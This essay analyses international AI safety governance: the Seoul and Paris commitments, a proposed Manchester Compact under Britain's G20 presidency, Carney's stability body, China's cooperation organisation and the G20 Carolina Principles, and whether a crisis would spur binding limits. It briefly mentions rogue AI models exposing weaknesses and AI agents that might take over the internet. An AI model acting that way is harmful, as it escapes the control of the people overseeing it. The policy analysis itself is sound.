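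In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to define the risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, which made the promise easy to weaken, but it did at least commit them to stop at a defined level of risk. The Paris declaration cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not repeat this promise. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, noted the absence of shared risk limits and reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought the declaration lacked teeth.

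Other promises have large exceptions. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practice, so a company that already admits some evaluators may not have to change anything. They also promise to obey safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most powerful authority is the American government, which did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

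The governments published different versions of the text. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian version omits it. The difference may be a drafting slip, but in a treaty states would have to agree on the wording, because it would determine what inspectors could demand.

The declaration could still have some effect. A regulator can compare a company's conduct with what its chief executive signed, and a broken public promise can count as deception under American consumer law. Legislators could also write the promises into law, and a company would find it awkward to oppose a duty it had already accepted. But all of this depends on somebody choosing to use the declaration, which it doesn't require anyone to do.

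### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham wants a broader agreement. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards, a few hours after Donald Trump promised to resist attempts to rein in AI (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). Burnham argued that Britain was well placed because it was America's closest ally, had deep ties with the EU, and worked with China, India and Brazil.

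Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December 2026, and Burnham hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" during its term. His office lists these principles for the compact: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The first task is to agree on technical standards, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* ("Coalition of the Willing" for AI, 2026), a Greek account of a Politico report. In Politico's report, a senior figure spoke of a "coalition of the willing-style approach".

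Unlike a coalition of the willing, the G20 acts by consensus, so any member can block a text. Burnham would need one that both Trump and Xi Jinping accept. He could try the G20 first and keep a coalition as a fallback, much as Clinton did over sanctions on North Korea. The fallback might also strengthen his position in the G20 if the United States and China believed that, without a G20 agreement, other countries would write the standards for their export markets.

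Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who chaired the G20 in 2009 and brought governments together to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks. Banks were failing in many of the participating countries, including the most powerful one, so their leaders needed a rescue and could not easily blame a rival. In AI, the United States is well ahead, and its president thinks regulation would help others catch up.

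Burnham may also be too late. The Manchester summit is in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), after the period in which Amodei feared that AI agents might become able to take over the internet. Barker thinks Burnham's timeline could shift dramatically, and Burnham's own views have changed quickly. He admitted that he had at first needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. By 30 November he was telling a parliamentary committee that the world was at a tipping point (ABC News, 2026, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*).

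Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Britain could impose tests on one of the leading developers without other countries' consent, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, although British law has little power over companies in California. Imposing those tests would make the compact more credible, but it might drive some of DeepMind's work abroad.

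### Carney's stability body and China's organisation

Mark Carney has proposed a body for technology stability. The obvious model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. The Board is not based on a treaty and cannot compel anyone. Through it, central banks, finance ministries and regulators from member countries, including the United States and China, agree on standards, write them into national rules, and review one another's progress.

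An AI version of the Board would suit governments that want to cooperate without giving up authority. Officials could also revise a standard much faster than diplomats could amend a treaty. But banking standards work because every member already has a regulator that can fine or close a bank, and few states have a regulator with similar powers over a frontier AI company. An AI board would therefore have little regulation to coordinate at first, unless joining required each member to create a regulator, as the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues would.

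China's alternative is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. It would coordinate rules and help developing countries build and use AI. It is not strictly a coalition of the willing, because it aims for universal membership.

The Chinese plan offers states help that the September and Paris signatories mostly discuss in general terms. A government in a poor country may care more about getting computers, trained staff and cheap models than about capability thresholds. But openness and technical help do not restrain anyone, and the plan sets no limit on Chinese companies.

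The United States is also promoting an AI alliance. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported in November that even European partners had reservations. If the United States and China each build their own group, both might weaken their safety rules to attract members.

### What the whole G20 accepted

Before Burnham's speech, the G20 had agreed on an approach to AI that was close to the opposite of what he wants. In early September, all its members backed the American-led Carolina Principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). The principles favour existing regulators over new AI bodies, and rules about demonstrated harms over rules about hypothetical ones. Existing regulators answer to their own governments, so this leaves each country in control of its own AI policy. Ministers also announced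 an AI Prosperity Compact to support training and partnerships with business.

Germany, Canada and Australia belong to the G20 and signed the September call less than three weeks later. The two texts are hard to reconcile. A capability threshold is useful because it applies before any harm has occurred, and an institution to monitor it would be a new AI body. Governments can sign both texts because neither is binding. On a charitable reading, the Carolina Principles concern ordinary uses of AI, such as lending or medicine, while the call concerns only the most capable models. But nobody has yet demonstrated the harm of losing control of a superintelligence, so on a strict reading the principles would exclude the danger that most worries supporters of a halt.

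Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission pointed to the weaknesses that rogue AI models had exposed, and said agreement among so many countries was not easy. TechRepublic interprets China's support as tactical, since both superpowers benefit from loose rules abroad. This is plausible and suggests a way for Burnham to proceed. Existing regulators can apply a common testing standard, so a compact limited to standards might not contradict the principles, but one that required companies to stop would be much harder to reconcile with them.

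### The groupings compared

None of these groups has legally binding rules for its members. The table compares what they had adopted or proposed. Its counts of American and Chinese participation are as of 22 September for the September call and 10 November for the Paris declaration.

| Grouping | Limits development? | Verifies compliance? | Rewards members? | Penalises outsiders? | United States or China? |
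|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing network | No | No, but compares test methods | Shared expertise | No | United States |
| September call | No | Proposes a body that could | No, asks for help for all countries | No | Neither |
| Paris declaration | No, but developers promise shutdown mechanisms | Some independent evaluation | No, findings would be public | No | Neither, but some American companies |
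| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Not among its four principles | Independent checks proposed | None announced | None announced | Seeks both |
| Carney's body, if it copies the Financial Stability Board | No | Members review one another | A say in the standards | No | Both belong to the Board |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, as proposed | No | No inspections proposed | Help with building and using AI | No | China |
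| G20's Carolina Principles | No | No | Training and partnerships | No | Both |

The groups that include both superpowers ask for the least, while the signatories of the September call, who include neither, ask for the most. We would expect an agreement among a few states to be more demanding than a universal one, but the September signatories have so far mainly made requests of others, such as companies and the UN.

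### Why the promises are thin

Economists' work on free riding predicts this result. With no reward for joining or penalty for staying out, a government will sign only agreements that require almost no sacrifice. Sierra Leone has no frontier developer, so signing the Paris declaration commits it to little. Companies can also sign easily because many of the duties resemble what they already do.

Another reason is that the states most willing to act control little of what needs restraint. The nine Paris governments have at most a tenth of the world's compute between them, and none has offered to share the Netherlands' losses if it used its chipmaking machines as leverage.

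Speed also encourages vague wording. The September call came nine days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and some governments added their names to the Paris declaration overnight. Leaders can endorse principles that quickly, but an inspection system would need technical work, legal advice and, in many countries, a vote in parliament.

States can make binding rules together when they already have institutions to enforce them. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers that sell the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU can fine violators up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The rules apply to American as well as European companies and go well beyond any promise in the Paris declaration. But the EU first spent decades building courts and a common market, and the law mainly covers models that companies put on that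 market, so most work inside foreign laboratories falls outside it.

Supporters of the declarations can argue that treaties often begin with vague promises. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did not limit any chemical, but two years later it led to the Montreal Protocol, which did. The 1992 climate convention also began with general obligations, but 34 years later emissions are still far above their 1992 level. The ozone negotiators had a trade penalty and substitutes for the chemicals, whereas superintelligence has no substitute. The declarations therefore seem more likely to grow into a testing regime than into a halt.

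### Would a crisis make states act?

Chatham House argues that a durable system may need a crisis, partly because the United States lacks an incentive to constrain its own companies. A disaster could change the US government's mind, and several historical cases support this.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours, and workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. By 26 September, states had adopted two conventions, one requiring them to notify others of accidents that might spread radiation across borders and one on emergency help. They moved fast partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already written guidelines on both subjects. States did not adopt rules on reactor safety until 1994, and those that joined enforce the rules mainly by reviewing one another's reports.

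The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a similar result. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, under water and in space, but they kept building warheads for more than 20 years. The 2008 financial crash led to Brown's summit and the Financial Stability Board within seven months, though the Board relies on persuasion.

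In these cases, a crisis quickly got states to communicate and coordinate, but did much less to make them give up power. This suggests that an AI crisis would be more likely to lead to incident reports and hotlines, which the United States and China have already begun to set up for AI, than to a halt.

A crisis can also fail to produce much agreement, or make rivalry worse. Covid-19 killed millions of people, yet states took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement. The United States stayed out, and the states that adopted it left the details of sharing virus samples and vaccines for later. The United States responded to the first Soviet atomic bomb test, in 1949, by building a hydrogen bomb. Americans who blamed China for an AI-enabled attack might race harder to develop AI, especially if investigators could not quickly prove who was responsible.

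AI has already had smaller crises, such as the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and the November attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. Declarations and summit plans followed, but no limits. These incidents may have been too small to bring about limits, but the crisis argument is hard to test if its defenders can say the same of any crisis that changes nothing.

The greatest danger of waiting is that the first large disaster may be irreversible. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance of a severe but survivable crisis and a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster (the numbers are invented). The irreversible disaster then has a one-in-three chance of coming first. If states need two years after a survivable crisis to make a coalition work, the chance that the irreversible disaster happens before the coalition is working rises to about 40%.

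Governments can shorten that delay by preparing, as the nuclear agency did before Chernobyl. They could agree now on how to investigate an AI incident, test inspections in willing countries, and draft an emergency rule for suspending large training runs. In the example, cutting the delay from two years to six months lowers the chance of being too late from 40% to about 35%. Preparation is worthwhile, but most of the risk in this strategy comes from the years spent waiting for a warning.
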